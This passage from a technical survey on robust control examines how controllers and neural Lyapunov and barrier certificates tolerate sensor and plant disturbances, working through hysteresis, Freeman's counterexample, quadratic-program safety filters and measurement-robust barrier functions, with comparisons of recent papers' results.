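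Another option is hysteresis. For example, the controller can store a direction q, equal to +1 for right and −1 for left, and reverse it only if the measured offset is more than 10 cm on the other side. The first choice can be wrong only if the robot is within ε of the centre line. A later measurement can then be at most 2ε on the wrong side, so the robot never reverses if ε ≤ 5 cm. This holds for every τ, including in continuous time. However, the robot may start on the wrong side and have up to 5 cm further to go, so it needs to begin at least 0.55 m from the obstacle instead of 0.5 m.

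The original certificate h has a crease at y = 0, where its slope changes sign. Hysteresis also replaces h with two smooth functions, qy + d − 0.5 for q = +1 and q = −1, and the controller uses one of them until it reverses. Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues construct a controller of this general kind, combining continuous motion with discrete switches, and prove that it is robust. *Data-Assisted Vision-Based Hybrid Control for Robust Stabilization with Obstacle Avoidance*, by Murillo-González and Poveda, combines hysteresis with a learned map from camera images to the vehicle's position.

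### When a controller without memory is enough

Artstein's theorem, from 1983, concerns plants of the form

dx/dt = g₀(x) + g₁(x)u₁ + … + g_m(x)u_m,

with no limits on the controls. Such a plant has a differentiable control Lyapunov function (CLF) exactly when it has a stabilising controller that is locally Lipschitz everywhere except perhaps at the target.

To prove one direction, start with the controller. The closed loop is stable, so a classical converse theorem gives it a smooth Lyapunov function, which is also a CLF for the plant. For the other direction, Sontag later found an explicit formula for the controller. With a single control, let a = ∇V·g₀ and b = ∇V·g₁, and set

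u = −(a + √(a² + b⁴))/b,

with u = 0 where b = 0. Then dV/dt = a + bu = −√(a² + b⁴), which is negative. Where b = 0 the control has no effect on V, but the definition of a CLF guarantees that a is negative there. In the running example, V = x² gives a = 2x² and b = 2x, so the formula produces u = −(1 + √5)x, or about −3.24x.

Artstein's theorem assumes exact measurements. In a 1999 paper, Ledyaev and Sontag allowed for errors and proved that a robust controller exists if and only if the plant has a continuously differentiable CLF, a result also stated in Sontag's survey. The control may enter the plant nonlinearly, and the controller may be discontinuous but must have no memory. Robustness here means that for every starting radius R and final radius r, one positive bound on sensor and actuator errors must work at every sufficiently fast sampling rate. The robot does not meet this requirement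 because its tolerance shrinks with τ.

A smooth V is enough for the certificate to tolerate small measurement errors. The controller chooses u = π(x̂) so that V decreases at the measured state x̂, which means ∇V(x̂)·f(x̂, u) < 0. If the error is small, replacing x̂ with the true state x while keeping u fixed changes ∇V and f only slightly, so ∇V(x)·f(x, u) is still negative. This holds even if π(x) is far from π(x̂), so the controller may be discontinuous.

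A jump in the controller is not harmful in itself. In the running example, suppose u = −2 when the measured state is positive and u = 2 when it is negative. Wherever |x| > ε in the safe set |x| ≤ 1, the measurement has the correct sign and the state moves inward at a speed of 2 − |x|, so V = x² decreases. In continuous time, this controller tolerates every ε below 1, while u = −2x tolerates only 0.5. The robot's problem is that its certificate has a crease exactly where the controller switches, so a tiny move from x̂ to x can reverse the certificate's gradient.

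The converse holds because rapid switching between two controls moves the state at an average of the two velocities. For example, the robot moves straight ahead if it switches rapidly between left and right. A robust controller must succeed even when measurement errors produce such averages, and a converse theorem then guarantees that a smooth V exists.

This can happen without a physical obstacle. Sontag simplifies the motion of a shopping cart to a point that can move only along circles through the target, in either direction. Any V has a maximum somewhere on each circle, and if V is smooth, no control can make it decrease there. The same is true at the peak that a pillar forces on a Lyapunov-barrier function. The plant therefore has no differentiable CLF. The obvious controller follows the shorter arc to the target, and small measurement errors near the top of the circle, opposite the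 target, can make it keep reversing direction indefinitely.

Combining the two theorems gives a practical conclusion for plants in which the control enters linearly. If any controller without memory tolerates small errors, then so does some controller that is smooth away from the target. This can fail for other plants. In Sontag's example,

dx₁/dt = u₂u₃, dx₂/dt = u₁u₃, dx₃/dt = u₁u₂,

the function |x|² is a smooth CLF, so a robust controller exists, but every such controller must be discontinuous somewhere away from the target.

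### Freeman's counterexample

In the Ledyaev–Sontag theorem, the tolerated error may depend on the starting radius R. Researchers had hoped for a stronger guarantee for plants in which the control enters linearly and which some continuous controller stabilises from every starting state. Malisoff and Sontag describe the conjecture that every such plant has a continuous, memoryless controller that keeps the state bounded under any bounded measurement error, with an eventual distance from the target that depends only on the size of the errors. Freeman disproved this in 1995.

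His plant has two state variables. Let z be the state x rotated clockwise by an angle of |x|² radians, so that |z| = |x|. In these coordinates,

dz₁/dt = −z₁,

dz₂/dt = |z|²z₂ + u.

With exact measurements, the controller u = −(1 + |z|²)z₂ gives dz/dt = −z. The function V = |x|² then satisfies dV/dt = −2V everywhere, so it is a valid nominal certificate of global exponential stability.

The weakness is the rotation, which becomes very sensitive to distance far from the target. Suppose z₁ = 0 and z₂ = r > 0, and the sensor reports the correct direction of x but a distance of √(r² + π) instead of r. The rotation angle is then wrong by π, so z₂ appears to be negative. The distance error needed is only about π/(2r), which is 0.16 at r = 10 and 0.01 at r = 157.

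Any continuous controller without memory that stabilises the plant under exact measurements must apply a positive u when z₁ = 0 and z₂ is negative, because z₂ would otherwise keep falling. Under the false measurement, it applies this positive u while z₂ is actually positive. Then dz₂/dt > z₂³, and the state reaches infinity in finite time. Small errors can keep producing the false measurement throughout, because the error needed shrinks as r grows. So for every ε > 0, the system has starting states from which errors no larger than ε make it blow up.

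This is consistent with the positive results for bounded regions. Sanfelice and Teel point out in *On hybrid controllers that induce input-to-state stability with respect to measurement noise* that with a continuous plant and a continuous stabilising controller, every closed and bounded set of starting states has some positive tolerance to measurement error. In Freeman's example this tolerance is at most about π/(2R) for a disc of radius R, so no single positive tolerance works for all R.

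Sanfelice and Teel use memory to overcome the counterexample. Their controller pushes z₂ in a stored direction, with a strength that depends on the measured distance from the target. If the direction is wrong, the distance grows, and the controller reverses direction when the distance reaches twice a stored value. A small error may reverse the apparent sign of z₂, but it barely affects the measured distance. The controller does not require the error bound in advance.

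*Input-to-state stability with respect to measurement disturbances for one-dimensional systems* (1999) proves that for plants with one state variable and linear controls, a continuous controller that varies periodically with time can achieve the conjectured property. It also gives counterexamples for controllers that do not vary with time.

### Controllers computed by a quadratic program

Safety filters and other controllers based on a control barrier function often compute the control at each state by solving a quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic cost under linear constraints. A small change in the state can change which constraints are active, so it is not obvious that the control varies continuously.

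Xu and colleagues give sufficient conditions. Write the plant as dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, and let A(x) = ∇h·f(x) + α(h(x)) and B(x) = ∇h·g(x), so the barrier condition is A + Bu ≥ 0. The smallest control that satisfies it is

u = 0 if A > 0, and u = −ABᵀ/|B|² otherwise.

This controller is locally Lipschitz if f, g, α and the gradient of h all are, there are no limits on u, and B(x) is nonzero at every state in the region. The same holds when the program includes a Lyapunov condition that it may relax, provided V also has a locally Lipschitz gradient. The relaxation variable keeps the two constraints independent even when they would otherwise restrict the control in the same direction. On a closed and bounded region, the controller then has a finite Lipschitz constant.

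The requirement on B matters because the formula divides by |B|. Suppose a robot moves forward at 1 m/s towards a round pillar of radius 0.5 m whose centre is 1 m ahead, and the controller can choose only the sideways speed u. Let y be the robot's offset to the right of the pillar's centre, let h be the squared distance from the centre minus 0.25, and let α(h) = h. Then B = 2y, which is zero when the pillar is directly ahead, and no u satisfies the condition there. For a small nonzero offset, A is about −1.25, so the program returns u ≈ 0.625/y. This is 125 m/s to the right at y = 5 mm and 125 m/s to the left at y = −5 mm.

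If the robot can also control its forward speed, B is nonzero everywhere outside the pillar and the program's solution is locally Lipschitz. But if the goal is directly behind the pillar, the filter only slows the robot as it approaches, and the robot never gets past the pillar.

### Neural controllers

Neural controllers with ordinary activation functions are continuous, even when their output is clipped, so the continuity argument from the previous section applies to them. If a smooth V strictly decreases on a closed and bounded region, there is a single ε > 0 such that, with measurement errors smaller than ε, V still decreases at every state outside a small sublevel set around the target. In discrete time, the same argument applies to the change in V at each step, and V only has to be continuous.

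The argument does not show how large ε is. A network with a steep slope can approximate a switch arbitrarily closely, but the guaranteed margin shrinks as the slope increases. In the running example, a continuous replacement for the switching controller is u = −2x/b, clipped to ±2. It has a Lipschitz constant of 2/b, and the margin formula for the safe set |x| ≤ 1 guarantees a tolerance of b/2. For b = 0.01 the guarantee is 0.005, but the true tolerance is 0.995, because only the sign of the measurement matters near the edge of the set.

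Around an obstacle, the true tolerance can be as small as the guaranteed one. Suppose a network sets the robot's sideways speed to ŷ/b, clipped to ±1 m/s, where ŷ is the measured value of the robot's offset y from the centre line. At y = 0 the robot hits the flat obstacle even with a perfect sensor, so any certified region must leave out a strip around the centre line. From a start 1 m away, the robot gets past only if |y| is at least 68 mm when b = 0.5 m, or 0.25 mm when b = 0.1 m. A certificate for the steeper network (b = 0.1 m) can therefore cover almost every start, but at the edge of this larger region an error of 0.25 mm can make ŷ zero and send the robot straight into the obstacle.

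Certifying the largest possible region leaves no margin for measurement error with either network, so the steep slope is not itself the cause. If we certify only starts with |y| ≥ 68 mm, the steeper network tolerates errors of more than 67 mm, while the gentler one still tolerates none, because it has no time to spare at the edge of that region.

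## Does robustness to disturbances in the plant cover errors in the sensors?

Most neural certificates that researchers call robust allow for a disturbance that changes the plant's next state, but assume that the controller measures this state exactly. Such a certificate can also cover sensor errors if the disturbance it allows for is large enough and can act on every state variable.

Tolerance to plant disturbances can differ widely from tolerance to measurement error. With a plant disturbance w, the running example becomes x⁺ = (1.1 − 0.1k)x + w under the controller u = −kx. The safe set |x| ≤ 1 tolerates any |w| ≤ 0.1 for both k = 2 and k = 20, but it tolerates ten times as much measurement error with k = 2 as with k = 20.

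### Decrease over a ball of next states

Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, consider a task in which the state must reach a goal set without entering an unsafe set on the way. Their certificate is a function V, bounded below, that satisfies three conditions for some constants α > β and ζ > 0:

- V(x) ≤ β at every starting state.
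- V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state.
- At every state x outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β, V(x) − V(y) ≥ ζ for every y within a distance δ of f(x, π(x)).

The nominal version of the third condition requires the decrease only at y = f(x, π(x)). The robust version requires it at every state that a disturbance of size δ could produce. V therefore falls by at least ζ at each step under any such disturbance. If c is a lower bound on V, the state must reach the goal within (β − c)/ζ steps. V stays at or below β until then, so the state cannot be unsafe.

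A nominal certificate already has some robustness of this kind. Suppose V falls by at least ζ at every undisturbed step, and let L_V be its Lipschitz constant. A disturbance of size δ raises the next value of V by at most L_V δ, so V still falls by at least ζ − L_V δ. This is positive if

δ < ζ/L_V.

In the running example with u = −2x, let V = |x| and the goal be |x| ≤ 0.2. Outside the goal, V falls by more than 0.02 per step, and L_V = 1, so the certificate tolerates any δ below 0.02. This limit is exact, because under a constant push of 0.02 a state that starts above 0.2 approaches 0.2 but never enters the goal.

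### Three training losses

Wang and colleagues compare three ways to train for the robust condition. Each penalises sampled states outside the goal where V(x) ≤ β.

- The adversarial loss uses projected gradient ascent to look for the state ŷ in the ball with the highest V, and penalises max(0, ζ − V(x) + V(ŷ)). The search may miss the worst state.
- The neighbourhood loss replaces the search with a Lipschitz bound and penalises max(0, ζ + L_V δ − V(x) + V(f(x, π(x)))). When it is zero, the robust condition holds at every sampled state, but not necessarily between samples.
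- The Lipschitz penalty keeps the nominal decrease loss and adds max(0, P − τ), where P is the product of the largest stretching factors of V's weight matrices and τ is a limit. If a verifier then proves the nominal conditions, the formula δ < ζ/L_V extends the proof to disturbances at every state.

The formula gives a larger certified disturbance when ζ is large and L_V is small, so the designer first finds the largest ζ for which nominal training still succeeds, and then the smallest τ. On one of the tasks below, reducing ζ from 0.01 to 0.001 cut the certified disturbance from 0.012 to 0.003. Training with τ = 0.8 did not converge within 12 hours, although τ = 1 worked.

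Reinforcement learning produces the initial controller. The controller and V then train together in a counterexample-guided loop. The neural network verifier Marabou searches for counterexamples, and the loop adds samples from around each one to the training data.

### The pendulum and docking experiments

The first task is to bring a pendulum close to upright at low speed. The second is to steer a small spacecraft to within a short distance of another without drifting too far away or moving too fast. This second system has four state variables, two for position and two for velocity. In both tasks, the disturbance can change each state variable by up to δ at every step.

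Wang and colleagues measure robustness by using Marabou to check the robust condition directly, bisecting on δ to find the largest value that passes. The table gives this value for the main experiment and the mean when they repeated the training five times.

| Training method | Pendulum | Pendulum, five runs | Docking | Docking, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.0015 | 0.0042 | 0.0094 | 0.0086 |
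| Adversarial loss | 0.0078 | 0.0081 | 0.0131 | 0.0124 |
| Neighbourhood loss | 0.0033 | 0.0062 | 0.0156 | 0.0154 |
| Lipschitz penalty | 0.0084 | 0.0072 | 0.0172 | 0.0163 |

The paper reports an improvement of "up to 4.6 times", which refers to the rise from 0.0015 to 0.0084 on the pendulum. That is an increase of 460%, so the new bound is 5.6 times the old one. The improvement was smaller in the repeated runs, where the best robust method certified about 1.9 times the nominal bound on both tasks, because the nominal method did much better on average than in the main experiment.

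The direct check also certifies much larger disturbances than the Lipschitz formula does. For the pendulum, ζ = 0.005 and τ = 3. Measuring disturbances by their largest coordinate multiplies the Lipschitz bound by √2, so the formula guarantees only δ = 0.005/(3√2), or about 0.0012, while Marabou certified 0.0084. For docking, the formula gives 0.005 and Marabou certified 0.0172.

Another reason the proof needs the direct check is that V jumps at the edges of the goal and the unsafe set. Wang and colleagues set V to −10 throughout the goal and to 1.2 throughout the unsafe set, whatever the network outputs there, so a Lipschitz constant of the network does not limit the size of the jumps.

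They also simulated the controllers from 10,000 starting states, with a disturbance chosen at each step to make V as large as possible. The next table shows the percentage of runs that reached the goal safely within 200 steps, for disturbances of different sizes.

| Training method | Pendulum, 0.005 | Pendulum, 0.008 | Pendulum, 0.01 | Docking, 0.01 | Docking, 0.03 | Docking, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
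| Nominal | 72 | 41 | 39 | 100 | 41 | 34 |
| Adversarial loss | 100 | 100 | 89 | 100 | 51 | 17 |
| Neighbourhood loss | 78 | 68 | 69 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| Lipschitz penalty | 100 | 100 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 83 |

The largest improvement is from 41% to 100%, a factor of 2.4. The adversarial loss worked best on the pendulum but generalised poorly on docking, where the training disturbances were no larger than 0.01. When the disturbances reached 0.05, controllers trained with this loss succeeded half as often as the nominal ones. Random disturbances of up to 0.05 caused no failures with any method on either task, so a test with only random disturbances would have shown no difference between the four methods.

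The paper lists sensor noise as one reason the next state may deviate from the model. In its experiments, however, the disturbance changes the plant's actual state, and the controller receives that state without error. It leaves perturbed observations to future work.

### Other certificates for plant disturbances

Earlier work on robust neural certificates also placed the uncertainty in the plant. The robust Lyapunov-barrier functions of Dawson and colleagues (2021) allow for unknown parameters such as a mass or a friction coefficient. The plant's equations must be affine in these parameters, and the parameters must lie in a region whose corners the designer lists as scenarios. For a fixed state and control, dV/dt is then largest at a corner, so a control that makes V fall fast enough in every scenario also does so for all the parameter values between them.

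At each moment, the controller chooses this control by solving a small optimisation problem with one constraint per scenario. In simulation, the method matched or outperformed robust model predictive control, which plans ahead against the worst case at every step, and used at most a tenth of the computation. However, training enforced the conditions only at random samples, and plots showed small, scattered violations. Dawson and colleagues argue that such violations cause only temporary overshoots, but concede that good simulations do not replace rigorous verification.

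Later in 2021, Zhang, Tu and colleagues studied how much extra data robustness requires (*Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient*). They learn V from n observed trajectories of a system whose equations are unknown and whose controller, if any, is fixed. An adversary perturbs the velocity dx/dt by at most a fixed amount or a fixed fraction of |x|. The probability that V fails on a new trajectory falls roughly as k/n, where k measures how flexible the family of candidate functions is. The rate is the same with and without the adversary, up to constant factors.

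The result assumes that trajectories from different starts approach each other exponentially and that the effect of each disturbance also fades exponentially. It also limits the adversary, since even dx/dt = −2x diverges if the adversary can add 3x. Zhang and colleagues tested the approach on a damped pendulum by alternately training V and generating new trajectories with a push in the direction of ∇V. They then changed the motion in four ways, including making the pendulum 10% longer and heavier. At the decrease rate used in training, the nominal V certified none of the changed trajectories and the robust V certified all of them. This is a statistical guarantee about new trajectories, and it again assumes the state is fully observed.

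Three papers from 2026 add formal verification. Wei and colleagues study dx/dt = f(x, u) + Gd, where the matrix G determines which state variables the disturbance d can affect. They require

∇V·f(x, π(x)) + |∇V·G| d̄(x) < 0

outside a small ball around the target, where d̄(x) is the largest possible disturbance at x. The second term is the most that d can add to dV/dt. Their verifier also bounds the curvature of the networks, which lets it use larger boxes. It checked the decrease condition for a planar quadrotor in about eight minutes and for a robot arm with eight state variables in nine and a half hours.

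On their pendulum, d is an unknown torque with an oscillating part of up to 0.1 N m. The certified region covers 72% to 75% of the state box, compared with 29% for the method of Chang and colleagues. The controller's Lipschitz constant may be as large as 38, so a measurement error of 0.0026 could change the torque by 0.1 N m. The certificate therefore covers errors up to about that size, but only if they replace the oscillating torque rather than add to it. Wei and colleagues suggest passing noisy measurements through a filter or state estimator, but their proof does not include one.

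The disturbance in the work of Junnarkar and colleagues also enters at the motor. Their certificate is a dissipativity condition, which allows V to rise by an amount that depends on the disturbance. In one experiment the condition is

V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ g²|d|² − |x|²,

where x on the right is the state of the plant alone. Adding this up over all steps shows that the sum of |x|² is at most V at the start plus g² times the sum of |d|². A second experiment replaces d with an unknown error of up to 25% of the commanded torque, and requires only that V not rise.

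The pendulum controller's tolerance to torque errors does not carry over to sensor errors, because a sensor error would disturb the controller's internal memory as well as the torque. The controller was given the pendulum's exact angle and speed. The certified area was 78 times as large as with a baseline that replaces the sine and the motor's limit with quadratic bounds, and 10 times as large in the second experiment. Most of this gain came from the verifier, α,β-CROWN, which certified areas 51 and 7.6 times as large for the baseline's controller and certificate before any training. Joint training then increased these areas by 52% and 35%.

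*Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu, 2026) has the most general disturbance model. The system is x⁺ = f(x, w), where w can be any value in a closed and bounded set and f need only be continuous. The aim is to find all the states from which the system stays safe and converges to a target set under every sequence of disturbances. Serry et al. characterise this region with a version of Zubov's equation that moves a whole set of possible states forward at each step, and they train a network V to satisfy it. A verifier then proves that, under every disturbance, V decreases at every state between a small known region and a larger one.

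In Serry and colleagues' work, f describes the closed loop, so it can include measurement error directly. If F is the plant and π a continuous controller, setting f(x, w) = F(x, π(x + w)) makes w the measurement error. The difficulty is constructing the initial region, a small known region around the target. Under persistent sensor error, the system settles in a set instead of at a point, and Serry and colleagues describe constructing an initial region for such sets as an open problem in general.

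| Method | Where the disturbance enters | Basis of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Dawson and colleagues | Parameters of the plant | Random samples |
| Zhang and colleagues | Velocity, in all state variables | Statistical bound |
| Wei and colleagues | Velocity, in chosen state variables | Branch and bound |
| Junnarkar and colleagues | Motor torque | α,β-CROWN |
| Serry and colleagues | Anywhere in the next-state function | α,β-CROWN or dReal |
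| Wang and colleagues | Next state, in all state variables | Marabou |

### Treating the measurement as the state

In discrete time, we can apply a certificate for plant disturbances to sensor errors without knowing how steep the controller is. We follow the measured state x̂ = x + e, which the controller receives exactly, instead of the true state x.

The true state moves to x⁺ = f(x, π(x̂)), and the next measurement adds a new error e⁺. Since x = x̂ − e, the next measured state is

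x̂⁺ = f(x̂ − e, π(x̂)) + e⁺.

We can write this as the nominal closed loop plus a disturbance:

x̂⁺ = f(x̂, π(x̂)) + w, where w = f(x̂ − e, π(x̂)) − f(x̂, π(x̂)) + e⁺.

Let L_f be the Lipschitz constant of f in x, with the control held fixed. The first two terms of w differ by at most L_f ε, because they use the same control and their states are at most ε apart. The last term is at most ε. Therefore

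|w| ≤ (1 + L_f)ε.

A certificate that tolerates plant disturbances of size δ = (1 + L_f)ε in every state variable thus applies to the measured state. Wei and colleagues handle an inaccurate model in a similar way, by treating the difference between the real and modelled motion as a disturbance.

The guarantee must then carry over from x̂ to x, which can be up to ε away. This requires three changes to the sets in the certificate:

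- The unsafe set grows by ε, so that x is safe whenever x̂ is outside the larger set.
- The goal shrinks by ε, so that x is in the original goal whenever x̂ is in the smaller one.
- The starting set grows by ε, because the first measurement may lie outside the original set.

For the pendulum of Wang and colleagues, L_f = 1.65 if we measure distances by the largest coordinate. The certified disturbance of 0.0084 therefore corresponds to a measurement error of 0.0084/(1 + L_f), or about 0.0032, which is 0.18° in the angle and 0.0032 radians per second in the speed. Marabou checked the original sets, not the adjusted ones. Without a new check, the certificate proves only that, if the first measurement lies in the starting set, the true state comes within 0.0032 of the goal and never goes further than that into the unsafe set.

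### Comparison with the slope-based bound

The margin derived earlier from Lipschitz constants follows the true state instead, which a measurement error shifts by at most L_u L_π ε per step. A certificate that tolerates plant disturbances of size δ therefore covers measurement errors up to δ/(L_u L_π) by this route, and up to δ/(1 + L_f) by the measured-state route. The second is larger when

L_π > (1 + L_f)/L_u,

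apart from the cost of adjusting the sets.

In the running example, f(x, u) = 1.1x + 0.1u, so L_f = 1.1 and the disturbance is at most 2.1ε. With u = −2x̂, the measured state satisfies |x̂⁺| ≤ 0.9|x̂| + 2.1ε and settles within 21ε of the target. The true state then settles within 22ε of the target, although the direct calculation gave 2ε. For the safe set |x| ≤ 1, the guaranteed tolerance is 1/22 (about 0.045) instead of 0.5.

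The bound is loose because it treats the disturbances at successive steps as unrelated. They are related because w = −1.1e + e⁺, so each error enters twice, first as e⁺ and one step later as −1.1e. By then the closed loop has shrunk the first contribution to 0.9 times the error, so the two add up to −0.2 times the error.

The figure of 21ε holds for every controller whose closed loop shrinks |x| by at least a tenth per step, regardless of the controller's slope. The slope-based bound is L_π ε, so the measured-state bound on |x̂| is smaller once L_π exceeds 21. A linear controller u = −kx cannot benefit in this example, because the closed loop is unstable for k > 21, but a nonlinear controller can be much steeper than that in places and still stabilise the plant.

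The robot that steers left or right around an obstacle has a controller that switches abruptly, so the slope-based bound gives zero tolerance. With sideways speed v and update interval τ, the offset changes by vτ at each step and L_f = 1, so |w| ≤ 2ε. The measured offset |ŷ| grows at every step if vτ > 2ε, which gives a tolerance of vτ/2, equal to the true tolerance found earlier.

The slope at which the measured-state bound becomes better depends on the plant. The next table gives this slope, calculated from the plants' equations, for the running example and the two tasks of Wang and colleagues.

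| Plant | L_f | L_u | Threshold for the controller's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1.1 | 0.1 | 21 |
| Pendulum | 1.65 | 8 | 0.33 |
| Docking spacecraft | 2.0 | 0.083 | 36 |

The pendulum is light and its motor is strong, so a small change in the control moves the next state a long way. The measured-state bound is therefore better unless the controller's slope is very small. The spacecraft's thrusters barely change its motion in one step, which favours the slope-based bound. In practice, the comparison uses an upper bound on the controller's slope, which may be far above the true slope. Wei and colleagues, for example, set slope limits between 3 and 84 for their controllers.

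Faster sampling weakens the measured-state bound. With a step of τ seconds, the running example has L_f = 1 + τ and shrinks |x| by the fraction τ per step, so the measured state settles within (2 + τ)ε/τ. This is 21ε for τ = 0.1 and 201ε for τ = 0.01. The bound grows because the sensor can add a new error of size ε at every step, however short, while a shorter step gives the controller less time to correct it.

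In continuous time, the argument fails unless the error changes at a limited rate, because the velocity of x̂ includes de/dt, which has no upper limit if the measurement can jump. The argument therefore does not extend the continuous-time certificates of Dawson and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues to ordinary sensor noise. It also fails for the discrete-time certificate of Junnarkar and colleagues, because a new measurement error can change the measured angle and speed independently, while a disturbance to the motor's torque cannot.

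## How are barrier conditions tightened for errors in the state estimate?

The calculations so far determine how much measurement error a finished controller and certificate cover. A safety filter can instead allow for the error when choosing the control by enforcing a stricter barrier condition.

For a plant dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, the ordinary barrier condition is A(x) + B(x)u ≥ 0, where A(x) = ∇h(x)·f(x) + α(h(x)) and B(x) = ∇h(x)·g(x). A(x) depends on the drift f(x), the plant's motion without control. B(x) measures how strongly, and in which direction, the control changes h. The filter has only the estimate x̂ and the error bound ε, but the condition has to hold at the true state x.

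Researchers tighten barrier conditions in two main ways. Point-based conditions evaluate A and B at the estimated state and require a margin. Set-based conditions require a single control that satisfies the ordinary condition at every state the system could be in.

### A margin from Lipschitz constants

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, derive a point-based margin by asking how much worse the condition can be at x than at x̂. Let L_A and L_B be Lipschitz constants of A and B. Moving from x̂ to x lowers A by at most L_A ε. It lowers Bu by at most L_B ε|u|, because the control multiplies any error in B. Therefore

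A(x) + B(x)u ≥ A(x̂) + B(x̂)u − ε(L_A + L_B|u|).

If the filter keeps the right-hand side at or above zero, the ordinary condition holds at the true state, and the original safe set stays invariant. Dean and colleagues call h a measurement-robust control barrier function if, for every estimate that can occur, there is a control that keeps the right-hand side at or above zero. When ε = 0, this is the definition of an ordinary control barrier function.

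In the running example, take α(r) = r. Then h = 1 − x² gives A = −2x² + (1 − x²) = 1 − 3x² and B = −2x. On the safe set |x| ≤ 1, the steepest slopes of the two parts of A are 4 and 2, so L_A = 6, and L_B = 2. With u = −2x̂, the measurement-robust condition becomes

1 + x̂² ≥ ε(6 + 4|x̂|).

The condition is hardest to satisfy at |x̂| ≈ 0.30, where it requires ε ≤ 0.151. Estimates can also fall slightly outside the safe set, where the constants are larger, but the condition has enough slack there to allow for this. It therefore certifies an error of about 0.15, although the controller tolerates 0.5.

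Most of the loss comes from adding up worst cases that cannot occur together. At x̂ = 0.3, A falls at a rate of 1.8 as x increases, well below the 6 used in the bound. With u fixed at −0.6, Bu rises at a rate of 1.2, which cancels most of that fall. A + Bu therefore changes at a rate of 0.6, but the bound uses 7.2. Tuning α does not help much, because with α(r) = γr and the same controller, no value of γ raises the certified error above 0.18.

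### Why some barrier functions fail the stricter condition

The penalty on |u| limits how much a strong control can help. A control of size |u| can contribute at most |u|(|B(x̂)| − L_B ε). If |B(x̂)| is greater than L_B ε, a large enough control can satisfy any requirement, provided the actuators have no limits. If it is smaller, any nonzero control makes the condition harder to satisfy, so the best choice is u = 0 and the drift alone must satisfy it.

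An ordinary barrier function needs a safe drift only where B is exactly zero. A measurement-robust one needs it wherever |B(x̂)| ≤ L_B ε, and with a margin of L_A ε. An ordinary barrier function qualifies only if

ε < max(|B(x̂)|/L_B, A(x̂)/L_A)

at every possible estimate. In the running example, the right-hand side is the larger of |x̂| and (1 − 3x̂²)/6, and its lowest value is 0.155, at |x̂| = 0.155. For errors of 0.155 or more, h = 1 − x² is no longer measurement-robust, whatever the controller. The condition fails near the middle of the safe set, where the state is in no danger, because the constants come from the edge.

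A designer cannot easily list all the estimates that a sensor might produce, so Dean and colleagues also give a version of the test that uses true states but tolerates only half as much error. They use this version to decide where to collect training data. Suppose a learned map estimates the state from camera images with an error of at most ar + σ/√n, where n is the number of training images from states within a distance r of it, and a and σ are constants. The tolerated error varies across the safe set, so the designer should take more images near states where the tolerated error is small. The argument assumes that a single measurement determines the whole state.

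The term in |u| also turns the filter's quadratic program into a second-order cone program, which is still convex and fast to solve. Because the program may have no solution, implementations often add a heavily penalized slack variable that allows the safety condition to be violated. The filter then always returns a control, but that control may not satisfy the condition.

Dean and colleagues tested the measurement-robust filter on a simulated Segway that had to keep its tilt and tilt rate within limits. With a constant error of 0.2 in the measured tilt, the Segway left the safe set under an ordinary filter but stayed inside it under the measurement-robust one. The outcomes were the same when a model trained on 800 images supplied the position and tilt. The estimation error in the measurement-robust run peaked at 0.201, just above the assumed bound of 0.2.

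Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) ran the first hardware test in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*. They drove a Segway at 1 m/s towards a line that it must not cross, 2 m from the origin, and assumed an error of up to 0.4 m in the camera-based position. With an ordinary filter, the Segway crossed the line after 6.7 seconds while its estimated position was still on the safe side. The measurement-robust filter stopped it in time. To make it likely that a safe control always exists, this filter allows only states from which a backup controller can bring the Segway to a safe balanced position within a second. Both groups estimated at least some of the Lipschitz constants by sampling, so the theorem's guarantee does not fully apply to the experiments.

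### A margin for the error in the control

The robust control barrier functions of Nanayakkara and colleagues also add a margin at the estimate, but the size of this margin does not depend on ε. The condition is

A(x̂) + B(x̂)u ≥ γ₁|B(x̂)| + γ₂|B(x̂)|²,

where the designer chooses γ₁ > 0 and γ₂ > 0. Suppose a controller π satisfies it at every state. At the true state, π(x) would be safe with room to spare, but the plant receives π(x̂). As before, the two controls differ by some d with |d| ≤ L_π ε, which lowers A + Bu by at most |B(x)||d|.

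If |d| ≤ γ₁, the first part of the margin covers this loss, and the original safe set stays invariant. If |d| is larger, the part of the loss that remains uncovered is at most

(|d| − γ₁)²/(4γ₂),

which is the maximum of y|d| − γ₁y − γ₂y² over all y ≥ 0. The system then stays in an inflated safe set that grows gradually with the error.

In the running example, u = −2x satisfies this condition for γ₁ just below 1 if γ₂ is small. Since |d| ≤ 2ε, the guarantee covers errors up to γ₁/2, or just under 0.5. This is well above the 0.15 from the measurement-robust condition because it uses the controller's actual slope. But for a filter that solves an optimisation problem at every step, that slope can be large or hard to calculate. Raising γ₁ and γ₂ can also make the controller steeper, which increases d, so larger margins do not always extend the guarantee to larger errors.

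Without limits on the control, every ordinary barrier function satisfies the robust condition for some control, because the margin vanishes wherever B does. The designer also needs no error bound to build the filter, only to calculate what it guarantees. The measurement-robust condition promises nothing once the error exceeds its assumed bound. Nanayakkara and colleagues show the effect on the plant

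dx/dt = x(x − 1.05)(x + 1.05) + (1 − x²)u

with the safe set |x| ≤ 1. They started it slightly outside this set, at x = 1.3. Beyond a certain constant error, the state grew without bound under the measurement-robust controller, but it stayed bounded under theirs.

Fixed margins can make a filter too cautious when the actual error is small. In a simulation of a robot in a corridor, setting γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 kept the robot so close to the centre line that it stopped following its reference path, although the error was only 0.1.

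In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) choose new values of γ₁ and γ₂ at every step. Their filter samples 100 states within the current error bound, calculates the control it would apply at each, and takes the largest difference as an estimate of |d|. It then searches a grid for the γ₁ and γ₂ that minimise the predicted inflation of the safe set. Because the filter checks only a sample of states, it can underestimate |d|.

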